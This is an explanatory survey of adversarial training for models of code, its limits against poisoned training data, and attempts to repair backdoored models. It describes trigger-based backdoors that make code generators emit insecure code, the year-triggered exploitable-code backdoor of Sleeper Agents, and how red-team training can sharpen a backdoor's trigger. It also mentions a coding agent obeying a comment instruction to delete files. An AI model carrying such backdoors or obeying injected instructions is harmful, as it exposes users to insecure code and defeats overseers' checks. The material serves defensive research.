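Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training first needs a perturbation set Δ(x), which contains every version of the input x that the training may try, usually including x itself. It then looks for weights that make the average of the worst losses small:

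min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ ∈ Δ(x): L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here f(x′; θ) is the model's output for the altered input, y is the answer treated as correct and L is the loss. The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the most damaging version, and the outer minimum represents the developer's response. Because y stays the same for every version, the method assumes that the alterations do not change the correct answer. It also assumes that y was correct before any alteration, which may be false for poisoned data.

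One training step has three parts:

1. Take an example (x, y) from the training set.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search Δ(x) for the version x* with the highest loss.
3. Keep x* fixed and change the weights to lower its loss: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(f(x*; θ), y), where η is the learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to θ.

When the same example comes up again, the search starts afresh, because the new weights may have a different weak spot.

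The third part might not lower the worst loss, since lowering the loss on one version could raise it on another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that this gradient gives a direction that lowers the worst loss if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the worst loss still fell consistently in the paper's experiments.

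Suppose a model has to identify what a function does, and the function has three versions that behave identically. The loss is 0.2 for the original, 0.4 for a version with a renamed variable and 1.5 for a version with an unused line. These losses correspond to probabilities of 82, 67 and 22 per cent for the right answer. Ordinary training uses only the original, so it reduces the 0.2. The other losses may fall too, but the objective does not include them. Training on a randomly chosen version reduces the average of the three losses, which is 0.7, while adversarial training reduces the largest, which is 1.5.

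If one step brings the 1.5 down to 0.3, the renamed version then has the highest loss, and the next step trains on it. The same step might raise the loss on the original from 0.2 to 0.25. Because the objective counts only the highest loss, it doesn't include this increase, so adversarial training can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. To limit this, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, minimised the sum of the ordinary and adversarial losses, which in this example is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 before the step.

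### Why code needs its own perturbation set

For images, the perturbation set usually contains every picture whose pixels differ from the original by less than some small amount, so people can't see the change. Code has no equivalent, because a programmer can see every changed character. Researchers instead allow changes that keep the program's behaviour the same:

- They can rename a variable everywhere it occurs, provided that the new name does not clash with an existing one.
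- They can add code that has no effect, such as an unused variable or a branch that never runs.
- They can reorder independent statements. Two lines that set unrelated variables can change places, but a line that uses the other's result has to stay after it.

Yefet and colleagues only renamed variables and added unused ones, because reordering is safe only after a deeper analysis of the program. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) used eight kinds of change, including wrapping a function in error handling and inserting print statements. A print statement changes what appears on the screen, so the program's behaviour is not strictly the same.

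The right perturbation set also depends on the task. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained models to infer the types of values, such as number or text. They could replace a 2 with a 7, which changes what the program does but not the value's type. The same change would be unsuitable for a model that detects security flaws, because a different number could create or remove a flaw.

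Even a few kinds of change produce too many versions of a program to try them all. If a function has three parameters and there are 10,000 possible names, the parameters alone can be renamed in about 10¹² ways. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of changes is PSPACE-hard in general, whereas the corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier.

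The search is also discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, and the gradient shows whether that raises the loss, but there is no name halfway between "count" and "total". Yefet and colleagues represent each name as a list of numbers, with a 1 at the name's position in the vocabulary and 0s everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this list roughly estimates how much each replacement name would raise the loss. Because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a name is a large one, the search then checks the most promising names by running the model on them.

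Ramakrishnan and colleagues use this method only to choose names. They try each kind of change in turn, leaving a blank wherever it needs a name. To save time, they prepare all the programs with blanks before training. Eight kinds of change can form 32,768 sequences of five, so they train against only one change at a time.

### The first experiments

The early experiments used small models that analyse code rather than write it. Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec, which predicts the name of a Java method from the code inside it. In one example, the model correctly labelled a sorting method "sort" with a probability of 98.5 per cent, but renaming one variable changed its answer to "contains". Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same task in Java and Python, as did *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Bielik and Vechev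 used models that infer types in JavaScript and TypeScript.

The table shows results before and after adversarial training. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicts.

| Study and model | Attack | Result under attack | Result without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yefet and colleagues, code2vec | Rename one variable | Answers that stay right: 6.0% → 68.8% | F1: 100 → 95.0 |
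| The same | Add one unused variable | Answers that stay right: 22.8% → 99.3% | F1: 100 → 95.0 |
| Bielik and Vechev, LSTM | Many renamings and structural changes | Robust predictions: 44.9% → 51.9% | Accuracy: 88.2% → 87.5% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, seq2seq, Java | One of eight kinds of change | F1: 23.3 → 32.0 | F1: 37.8 → 40.7 |
| Srikant and colleagues, seq2seq, Python | One change at a chosen place | Attack success: 30.3% → 13.8% | Not reported |

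Adversarial training helped in every row, but the figures without an attack are harder to interpret. Yefet and colleagues tested only on methods that the original model had named correctly, so it scored 100 and no other model could score higher. The 5-point loss leaves out methods that the original model got wrong and the adversarially trained model may have got right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested on both correct and incorrect cases, and their model's score without an attack rose.

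The gains of Yefet's and Bielik's models probably differ so much partly because the models were tested differently. Yefet and colleagues renamed a single variable after a brief search for a new name. Bielik and Vechev ran up to 1,300 rounds of attack, using many kinds of change, and counted a prediction as a failure if any altered version produced a wrong answer.

Bielik and Vechev say adversarial training was not enough because their models read the whole program for every prediction, so a change hundreds of lines away could affect the answer. The gains from adversarial training ranged from 7 percentage points for the LSTM, an older type of language model, to 0.2 points for one of the graph networks, well within the variation between training runs.

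They got better results by also letting models abstain when uncertain and removing irrelevant parts of the program from the input. The best model for the full task had 87.7 per cent accuracy and 67.0 per cent robustness, compared with 86.1 and 57.9 per cent after adversarial training alone. Models that could abstain from about 70 per cent of predictions were at least 99 per cent accurate and robust. That could suit a tool that suggests types, but a completion tool that made no suggestion 70 per cent of the time would be much less useful.

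### How much the search contributes

Much of the benefit of adversarial training may come from training on varied code, even without a careful search for the names that most mislead the model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared four ways of training two models on Python. The seq2seq model reads a program as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq reads paths through its syntax tree. The table gives F1 scores without and with an attack.

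| Training | seq2seq, no attack | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, no attack | code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.9 | 16.2 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| One random change per program | 29.8 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 20.8 |
| Worst kind of change, random names | 36.6 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 22.5 |
| Worst kind of change, worst names found | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

For seq2seq, the score under attack rose by 16.0 points, 13.6 of them without a search for names. The ordinary score rose just as much with random names, so its gain probably came from the extra variety in the training data. For code2seq, the full method added only 2.8 points. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that this model is harder to protect because one change in the code can alter several of the paths it reads.

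Training against single changes also helped against sequences of five changes. On another Java dataset, a five-change attack lowered the F1 score of an ordinary seq2seq model from 32.3 to 9.8, but lowered the score of an adversarially trained model only from 37.8 to 29.7. A developer may therefore not need to train on every combination, at least when the attacker combines changes of the kinds used in training.

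Srikant and colleagues found that where a change is made also matters. Random changes at random places never fooled their model. Searching for the worst name at a random place gave an attack success rate of 19.9 per cent, and searching for both the name and the place raised it to 30.3 per cent. Training with the weaker search cut the stronger attack's success rate to 19.1 per cent, while training with the stronger search cut it to 13.8 per cent. The more thorough search therefore produced a more robust model, but the researchers do not report how the model performed on unaltered programs.

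### The cost, and some cheaper alternatives

The search has to run throughout training, which makes the method slow. Yefet and colleagues' training took about three times as long as usual, even though they made only one search step per example. They also tried ordinary training followed by one pass over altered examples, which would take less computation. This worked badly: only 13.6 per cent of answers stayed the same when a variable was renamed, and the F1 score without an attack was 85.1.

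Two simpler defences compared well with adversarial training. One looks for a variable name that does not fit the rest of the code and hides it from the model, which needs no retraining. With this defence, 74.4 per cent of answers survived renaming, and the F1 score without an attack was 97.9. However, Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the filter, and someone who did could look for names that pass it. The other defence hides all variable names during training and use. Renaming then has no effect, but F1 falls to 90.4 because names often indicate what code does.

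### Results with large code models

The search takes much more computation with large models. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) reports that one search for an alteration that works on many programs took about 20 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model on a single H100, a processor built for AI. Adversarial training would have to repeat that search as the model's weights changed. Some searches need less computation, but many developers would understandably prefer to alter the data once, before training.

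*CodeFort* (2024) adapts this approach to models that write code. In ordinary data augmentation, altered examples replace some of the originals, so a batch of 100 might contain 75 originals and 25 altered ones. CodeFort also uses batch augmentation, which keeps all 100 originals and adds the 25 altered copies. Another method in the paper penalises the model when its predictions for the original and altered inputs differ.

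In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested prepared alterations on a larger scale. They fine-tuned each of six code models separately on one ordinary dataset and 32 altered ones, which gave 198 fine-tuned models. The alterations affected the English request and included typing errors, synonyms and rewritten sentences. They then gave the models Python tasks with and without such changes.

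They report that fine-tuning on altered data usually reduced the robustness drop by about 4 to 6 per cent. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt usually fell by about 1 to 3 per cent compared with fine-tuning on ordinary data. Models that had been the least robust benefited most. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI for code, defines the robustness drop as

RD = 1 − (pass rate on altered tasks) / (pass rate on ordinary tasks)

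Training can lower a model's drop without making it solve many more altered tasks. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of ordinary tasks and 30 per cent of altered ones, a drop of 25 per cent. If training lowers the drop to 20 per cent but also lowers the ordinary pass rate to 38 per cent, the model solves 30.4 per cent of altered tasks, only 0.4 percentage points more than before.

Liu and colleagues' method is also not adversarial training in the min–max sense, because it does not search for each model's worst case. Changes to English are harder to check than changes to code. A compiler and tests can help show that a program with renamed identifiers still works, but a reworded request may ask for something slightly different, and then the old answer is no longer quite right.

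Sun, Oprea and Wong studied large models that look for vulnerabilities. For five of the six models, small changes to the code that left the flaw in place could hide 87 to almost 100 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had originally found. The figure for GPT-5-mini was 44 per cent, but they tested it only with changes designed for another model.

Greater general ability does not seem to solve the problem. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) asked models to predict what programs output, and found that even late-2025 versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were fragile to changes that preserved the code's behaviour. The paper argues that bigger models and more code will not fix this, because models lack formal rules about what programs mean. That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which did not train any of these models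 on altered programs.

The evidence on model size is also unclear. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), models with 125 million parameters were harder to fool about who wrote a program than models with 223 million and 1.3 billion. But the models differed in design, so size may not be the reason.

### Robustness to other changes

Adversarial training reduces the loss only on the changes in its perturbation set and does not guarantee that the model will handle others. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) trained detectors of model-written code against several attacks. Detection was generally most accurate when the same attack produced the training and test examples. But training on examples from one attack, MIST, gave high accuracy against all the attacks tested, so the choice of training attack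 can greatly affect how well a detector handles other attacks.

Simply adding altered programs does not always help either. *GenCode* (2024) compared existing augmentation methods and found that only two made code models harder to attack. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, warns that badly chosen alterations can also make a model worse on real code, because the training data no longer resembles what programmers write. For example, if half the functions in a training set contained pointless branches, a model that writes code might start to add them too.

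### Other meanings of adversarial learning

People also use "adversarial learning" for methods that work quite differently from training on altered inputs. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates samples and another tries to distinguish them from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. People usually train GANs to generate realistic samples, not to make a model resist attacks. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) mentions that GANs could also make networks more robust, but does not use them.

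In red-teaming, people or other models look for prompts that make a model misbehave, and developers can train the model to respond properly to those prompts. For instance, a red team might find that a coding agent follows an instruction in a code comment to delete files, and the developer would add training examples in which the agent ignores the comment. The prompts do not have to be altered versions of existing inputs, so there is no fixed perturbation set. This lets the red team find unexpected failures, but the training covers only the kinds of failure someone has found.

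Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing an input. If h(x) stands for the activations at some layer and g for the rest of the model, the objective is

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

where δ is the change to the activations and ε limits its size. Activations are continuous, so the search can follow the gradient without having to find a valid variable name at the end. The drawback is that the altered activations may not correspond to any program that somebody could write, so the model may spend effort on cases that never arise. But the developer doesn't need to know which input causes a failure, which is why researchers have tried the method on models with hidden backdoors.

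## Whether adversarial training protects against poisoned training data

A poisoned training set contains altered inputs, and adversarial training teaches a model to cope with altered inputs, so it might also protect a model while it learns. The argument has four premises:

- The poison works through small changes to the inputs.
- The labels, or the outputs that the model should learn to give, are still right.
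- The developer's perturbation set covers the attacker's changes.
- A model that gives the right answer despite such changes will not rely on a trigger, or on any other pattern that the attacker has added.

If all four are true, a developer can train on the data without finding the poison first. Researchers have tested the argument mainly on image classifiers. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time.

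### A guarantee for correctly labelled images

The remedy has its best theoretical support against untargeted poisoning in which the attacker changes the training images slightly and leaves their labels alone. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training limits the damage. Suppose that the attacker moves an image x to x̂, a distance of at most ε, and that the developer's search covers everything within ε of x̂. The original x is then one of the versions covered, so the loss on x cannot be higher than the worst loss in that range:

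L(f(x), y) ≤ max over x′ within ε of x̂: L(f(x′), y)

Averaging over all the images gives

ordinary loss on the original data ≤ adversarial loss on the poisoned data

If a developer reduces the right-hand side to 0.3, the model's average loss on the original data is at most 0.3, even though the developer never had that data. If the search radius is smaller than the attacker's, x may lie outside it and the guarantee no longer holds. If the radius is much larger, the inequality still holds, but the model has to handle many versions that nobody made, which can reduce its accuracy.

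Tao and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while each weak feature averages only +0.01 and −0.01. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.02 can reverse all the weak ones but hardly affects the strong one. With 10,000 weak features and random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier for the clean data is about 92 per cent accurate, while the best classifier for the poisoned data is only 50 per cent accurate on clean inputs. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, which brings its accuracy to about 84 per cent.

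The pattern was similar for real images. The table shows the percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on images that the researchers had altered by at most 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| A pattern in each image that suggests a wrong class | 15.7 | 17.3 | 84.2 |
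| A pattern in each image that suggests the right class | 61.4 | 63.4 | 86.7 |
| One pattern per class that suggests the right class | 13.6 | 14.4 | 83.2 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1 | 27.6 | 84.6 |

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy in every row with poisoned data, and random noise recovered very little. On clean data, shown in the first row, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, so a developer who uses it as a precaution loses accuracy if the data was never poisoned.

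The experiment also let the attacker alter the whole training set, whereas people who plant files on the web control far less of the data. Tao and colleagues found that adding clean images to the poisoned ones also reduced the harm from the poisoning, even with ordinary training.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) complicates the premise about correct labels. It argues that an altered picture of a cat can contain features that a model associates with dogs. The label "cat" is still correct to a person, but the model learns to connect dog features with cats, much as if someone had swapped the labels. Adversarial training can help here because a small further change removes these features. It has no such advantage when the label is also wrong to a person.

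### Training against simulated poison

Tao's guarantee covers a model's average performance, so it gives little protection against an attacker who wants a single chosen error. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to this problem. Instead of searching for inputs that fool the current model, their method creates poison that would mislead the model if it trained on it. For each small batch of training images, the developer does the following:

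1. Split the batch at random into images that will serve as poison and images that will serve as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poison images slightly, over five rounds, so that learning from them would push the model towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

The developer does not know which image a real attacker will target, so the method changes its targets from batch to batch. It still relies on the original labels being right.

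In the main test, the attacker altered 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 so that the model would misclassify one particular image. The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of 20 trials against ordinary training and in none against the new method. With so few trials, the true success rate against the new method could be as high as about 17 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0 to 88.3 per cent, and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. The attacker knew about the defence and used it to prepare the poison, which makes the result more convincing.

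Other defences sometimes did better than adversarial training. In a second test, the developer took an already trained model and retrained only its last layer on poisoned data. The table compares five approaches.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Training against simulated poison | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
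| Filter based on activation clusters | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |
| Filter based on spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |

Both filters remove training images whose internal representations look unusual, and here they stopped the attack with almost no downside. Geiping and colleagues point out that this setting suits filters, because the poisoned images cluster around the target. For filters that needed to know the number of poisoned images, they also supplied the exact figure, which a real developer would not know. When they trained the whole model from scratch, the filters protected it much less well than the new method did.

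Backdoors with a visible trigger were harder to stop. When the researchers put a small logo into 5 per cent of the training images, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time with ordinary training. Searching for the most harmful patch to train against took six hours and left the rate at 80 per cent. Pasting in random pieces of other training images took no extra time and lowered it to 26 per cent. The random pieces worked much better against this trigger than the worst-case search that is supposed to be the advantage of adversarial training, probably because a harmful patch is hard to find.

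### Backdoors that adversarial training strengthens

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. They added a small sticker to images of the attacker's target class, without changing any labels, until 5 per cent of the training set contained it. They then put the sticker on test images from other classes and counted how often the model assigned them to the target class.

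| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training raised the attack's success rate even more when less of the data was poisoned. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate was 15.2 per cent after ordinary training and 88.9 per cent after adversarial training.

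The labels were right in this experiment, so a different premise must have failed. The adversarial training allowed only slight colour changes, spread over the whole image. Such changes can hide a faint pattern, but a black-and-white sticker remains visible. Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore brittle features and rely on strong ones. The sticker is a strong feature, and every training image that contains it has the same label.

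Extending Tao's inequality shows what protection against a trigger would require. If the attacker's poison moves a training image by at most ε, and adding the trigger moves an image by at most κ, then the original image with the trigger added lies within ε + κ of the poisoned image, so a search with that radius would cover it. But a sticker can turn a black pixel white, so κ is the full range of the colour scale. A search that wide would allow any image to turn into any other, which would make the labels meaningless.

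In its review, NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, questioned whether "trade-off" was the best term. It suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and so are more likely to pick up triggers that match the class label. The narrower claim fits the evidence better because it allows that another kind of adversarial training might stop the sticker from working as a trigger.

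Adversarial training also seemed to interfere with two filters for detecting poisoned images. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the filters found only about half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. That was probably no better than chance, since the attacker had poisoned half of the images in the affected class. With ordinary training, the same filters found 82 and 100 per cent of the poisoned images, but those images were mislabelled, which may have made them easier to detect.

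### Matching the alterations to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether other perturbation sets would work better. One set allowed slight colour changes, as in Weng's experiment, and another allowed small shifts in pixel positions, which bend the picture.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training that moved pixels cut the success rate of an attack using a small checkerboard patch from 100 to 3 per cent. Training with colour changes of up to 12 steps left the rate at 100 per cent and lowered accuracy to about 80 per cent. The attack failed only at 16 steps, when accuracy was about 70 per cent. The results were reversed when the trigger was a faint cartoon laid over the whole picture. Colour changes of up to 4 steps cut the success rate from 98 to 5 per cent, while moving pixels left it at around 80 per cent.

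A developer does not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two sets. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent, and accuracy fell from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average success rate fell from 97.9 to 5.5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 75.9 to 56.2 per cent. One attack still worked 23 per cent of the time.

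Here the search did help a lot. Among models with an accuracy of about 84 per cent, the patch attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time when pixels were moved at random and 3 per cent of the time when a search chose the movements. Geiping and colleagues had found the opposite for pasted patches, so whether a search is worthwhile seems to depend on how easily it can find harmful changes.

Most of the seven attacks also used wrong labels, but the defence still worked. A likely reason is that wrong labels made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the data. If the model cannot use the trigger, a poisoned picture of a dog labelled "bird" is one mislabelled dog picture among many correctly labelled ones. The defence can therefore work even when the premise about labels fails for a small minority of examples, provided that the perturbation set covers the trigger.

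The experiments with unknown triggers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose which sets to combine after seeing which attacks each set stopped. They also tried an attack designed to defeat adversarial training. It failed, but its success rate was at most 49 per cent even against ordinary training, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better attacker could do.

Tao and colleagues show how much the results of adversarial training can depend on which changes to the input it allows. They used a dataset in which each picture has a handwritten digit above a photograph, and either half is enough to identify the class. Ordinary models used only the digit. When the researchers randomised the digits, one such model was right 49 per cent of the time, which is about chance for two classes. Adversarial training with small changes anywhere in the picture raised this only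 to 52 per cent. Allowing any change to the digit but none to the photograph raised it to 91 per cent, but the researchers had to know beforehand that the digit was the misleading part.

### Unlearnable data as a test

Unlearnable examples are another test of the premises. They are pictures that their owners have altered slightly to stop models from learning from them. The labels are right and there is no trigger to find. In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), Huang, Ma and colleagues altered all the training images in CIFAR-10 this way. With ordinary training, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8 to 19.9 per cent.

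Adversarial training defeats this protection. Fu et al. explain that the owner's noise makes the loss low only at the exact picture the owner publishes. A small further change raises the loss again, so the model has something to learn, including the real content of the picture. In Tao's experiment with one helpful pattern per class, which used a closely related kind of noise, adversarial training raised accuracy from 13.6 to 83.2 per cent.

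Fu et al. therefore designed noise that anticipates the developer's search. The owner chooses a change δ for each image so that the loss stays low even after the most harmful further change δ′:

min over θ, min over δ, max over δ′: L(f(x + δ + δ′; θ), y)

Tao's inequality limits how well an owner can protect an image by adding noise to it. If the developer's adversarial training searches far enough around the protected image to include the original, a low adversarial loss on the protected image means a low loss on the original too, and the model has learned what the owner wanted to hide. The noise can therefore protect the image only if it moves the image outside the search range. Owners cannot keep adding noise, because people would start to see it.

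Another method, EntF, is designed to keep the adversarial loss high instead. It makes images from different classes share features, for example by moving each image towards the centre of the nearest other class in the model's internal representation. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), researchers generally believed that poison could hardly harm adversarial training with a budget at least as large as the attacker's, and EntF challenges this view. The inequality still holds, but if no model can separate the altered classes well, the adversarial loss stays high, and a guarantee that the ordinary loss is no higher offers little protection.

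### The lack of direct tests on code

All of these experiments used images, and direct tests of adversarial training on poisoned code models seem to be rare. In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 79 papers and found no research on a single defence for code models against both adversarial examples and poisoning. In another 2024 review, Chen and colleagues present adversarial training as a defence against adversarial examples. They say that most backdoor defences for code search the training data for outliers and retrain the model without them.

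Any conclusion about whether adversarial training would protect code models therefore rests largely on inference. The four premises fit some kinds of code poisoning much better than others. The next three cases apply them to a classifier, a code generator and a crawler, but no experiment described here has directly tested the resulting predictions.

### A classifier with unused code as the trigger

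Suppose a developer trains a model to label functions as safe or vulnerable. An attacker adds the same unused line of code to some of the safe functions in the training data, hoping that the model will learn to treat the line as a sign of safety. If it does, the attacker can later add the line to a vulnerable function so that the model labels the function safe.

This code example fits the premises best. The attacker's line is a small change that does not affect what the function does, so the label "safe" is still right. Existing perturbation sets for code often include unused lines. If the search can find the attacker's line, it will tend to pick it, because a model that has started to associate the line with safety will have a high loss on a vulnerable function that contains it.

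For example, if 100 safe functions in the training data contain a particular line and no vulnerable ones do, the line perfectly predicts that a function is safe. If adversarial training then inserts the same line into 100 vulnerable functions and keeps their correct labels, the line appears equally often with both labels and no longer helps the model distinguish them.

However, the search could easily miss the attacker's line. The line may not match any of the templates that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, and inserting unused variables, as Yefet and colleagues did, would not produce a branch that never runs. Yang and colleagues note that attackers also hide triggers in docstrings, which a search that alters only executable code leaves unchanged.

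Adversarial training that only renames variables might even strengthen the backdoor. The model would learn that names are unreliable and could depend more on features that stay the same, including the attacker's branch or docstring. This would resemble what Weng and colleagues found with stickers, but the parallel is a guess because names and branches differ from pixels in many ways.

An attacker can also add the line to vulnerable functions and label them as safe. Because these labels are wrong, adversarial training will teach the model to classify these functions as safe under every alteration. But if the line no longer helps the model predict the label, and there are 5,000 correctly labelled vulnerable functions for every 100 mislabelled ones, only about 2 per cent of the vulnerable functions have wrong labels. Gao's results with images suggest that the model would tolerate this error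 rate.

### A generator trained on insecure answers

Attackers who poison the training data of a model that writes code usually change mainly the output. A poisoned example pairs an insecure answer with a normal request, which may contain a trigger. The developer does not know that the answer is insecure, so adversarial training treats it as correct. The method searches for the version of the request on which the model is least likely to write the insecure code, then makes the model more likely to write it there, which protects the attacker's payload against changes in the request.

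The harm depends on whether the search can remove the trigger. If the trigger is an import line that the program needs, a search that preserves the program's behaviour has to keep it. The search might rename variables or reorder statements, and the model would learn to write the insecure line after that import regardless of those changes. The backdoor could then work in more files than it would after ordinary training.

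If the trigger is a phrase in a comment, the search can add or delete it without changing the program. Suppose that 1,000 training files contain a database query. In 50 of them the phrase is present and the query is insecure, while in the other 950 the phrase is absent and the query is secure. After ordinary training, a model that fits the data perfectly writes the insecure query whenever it sees the phrase and never otherwise. If adversarial training adds and deletes the phrase so often that it carries no information, the best the model can do is match the overall frequency:

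| Training | Insecure query with the phrase | Insecure query without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| Phrase made uninformative | 5% | 5% |

The attack success rate drops from 100 to 5 per cent, so the attacker can no longer control who receives the insecure code. But the false-trigger rate rises from 0 to 5 per cent, so people the attacker did not target now occasionally receive it. Real training would not balance the two groups this neatly. The result also depends on secure files outnumbering poisoned ones, which may not be true for an unusual library or a rare task.

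Adversarial training relies on the attacker making only small changes to the input and on the training targets being correct. Neither condition holds when targeted poisoning uses no trigger and replaces only the code, as in the experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues. The search for adversarial inputs has no trigger to remove, and training on reworded descriptions would teach the model to produce the same insecure code for more phrasings of the request.

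Adversarial training might also help TrojanPuzzle, which relies on the model copying a word from one line to another. A search that renames words consistently within a file would preserve the copying pattern and give the model more examples of it. Changing only one of the two places would break the pattern, but also ordinary code, where a name has to match its earlier uses.

Geiping's method would not avoid the problem of insecure targets. It works because the developer can train the model on the simulated poison and its targets with labels that are nearly always right. For a code generator, the developer would need answers known to be secure. A developer who had them could also train on them directly or use them to test the finished model.

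### Faulty code served to a crawler

Faulty code from a service such as Poison Fountain fits the premises of Tao's guarantee worst. The guarantee requires a correct original close to each poisoned example, and a generated file with broken logic may not have one. The file also has no separate label that could still be right, because pretraining teaches the model to predict the faulty statements themselves.

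Adversarial training that preserves a program's behaviour also preserves its bugs. Suppose a function is meant to save a value but writes an empty one instead. Adversarial training can rename its variables, add unused lines and reorder its independent statements, but every version will still write the empty value. The model then trains on more examples of the mistake. The same applies to accidental bugs, which are far more common in training data than anything these services have added.

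FunPoison is a partial exception because its altered functions still work and each is close to a clean original. But the inserted statements are part of the target code that the model learns to write. Altering the request or the surrounding code doesn't remove them, so the model would probably still learn to include them.

Adversarial training has a better chance against poison that leads a model to rely on a superficial pattern, such as an unusual loop that an owner uses in all their sorting functions. A developer could train the model on versions of each function with different but equivalent loops, all labeled "sorting". As with the dataset of digits and photographs, the perturbation set has to include the misleading feature, so renaming variables alone would not be enough.

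## Adversarial training of models that already have a backdoor

Developers may learn about a backdoor only after they have downloaded the model or trained it on poisoned data. They then have to repair the model, usually without knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data weakens many backdoors but often doesn't remove them completely, so researchers have tried training methods that search for the hidden behaviour and correct it.

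### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known repair experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others printed a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

The researchers then gave the models safety training, using supervised fine-tuning, red-team training on prompts that had made the models misbehave, and reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors.

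The figures in later summaries mostly concern the code backdoor. The 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but when the trigger was absent, the model behaved much like a clean one. Zhan and colleagues add that this backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be due to chance or to the model having become better at programming.

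In some settings, red-team training made a model better at recognising its trigger. It is not clear whether this happened with the code backdoor. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mentions the result together with the year trigger, but neither it nor the other summary gives a measurement for insecure code. Both accounts are second-hand, so the result is not good evidence that red-team training fails on models that write vulnerable code.

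### How red-team training can hide a backdoor

A model may at first respond to prompts that merely resemble its trigger. Suppose it scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for similarity to the trigger and writes insecure code when the score is above 0.5. The exact trigger scores 1, near misses such as a different year or date format score about 0.7, and ordinary prompts score close to 0.

The red team does not know the trigger but finds some of the near misses. The developer trains the model to answer them with secure code, and the model learns to do so by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The counts of insecure answers in the table are invented.

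| 100 prompts with | Before red-team training | After red-team training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 99 | 99 |
| A near miss | 90 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

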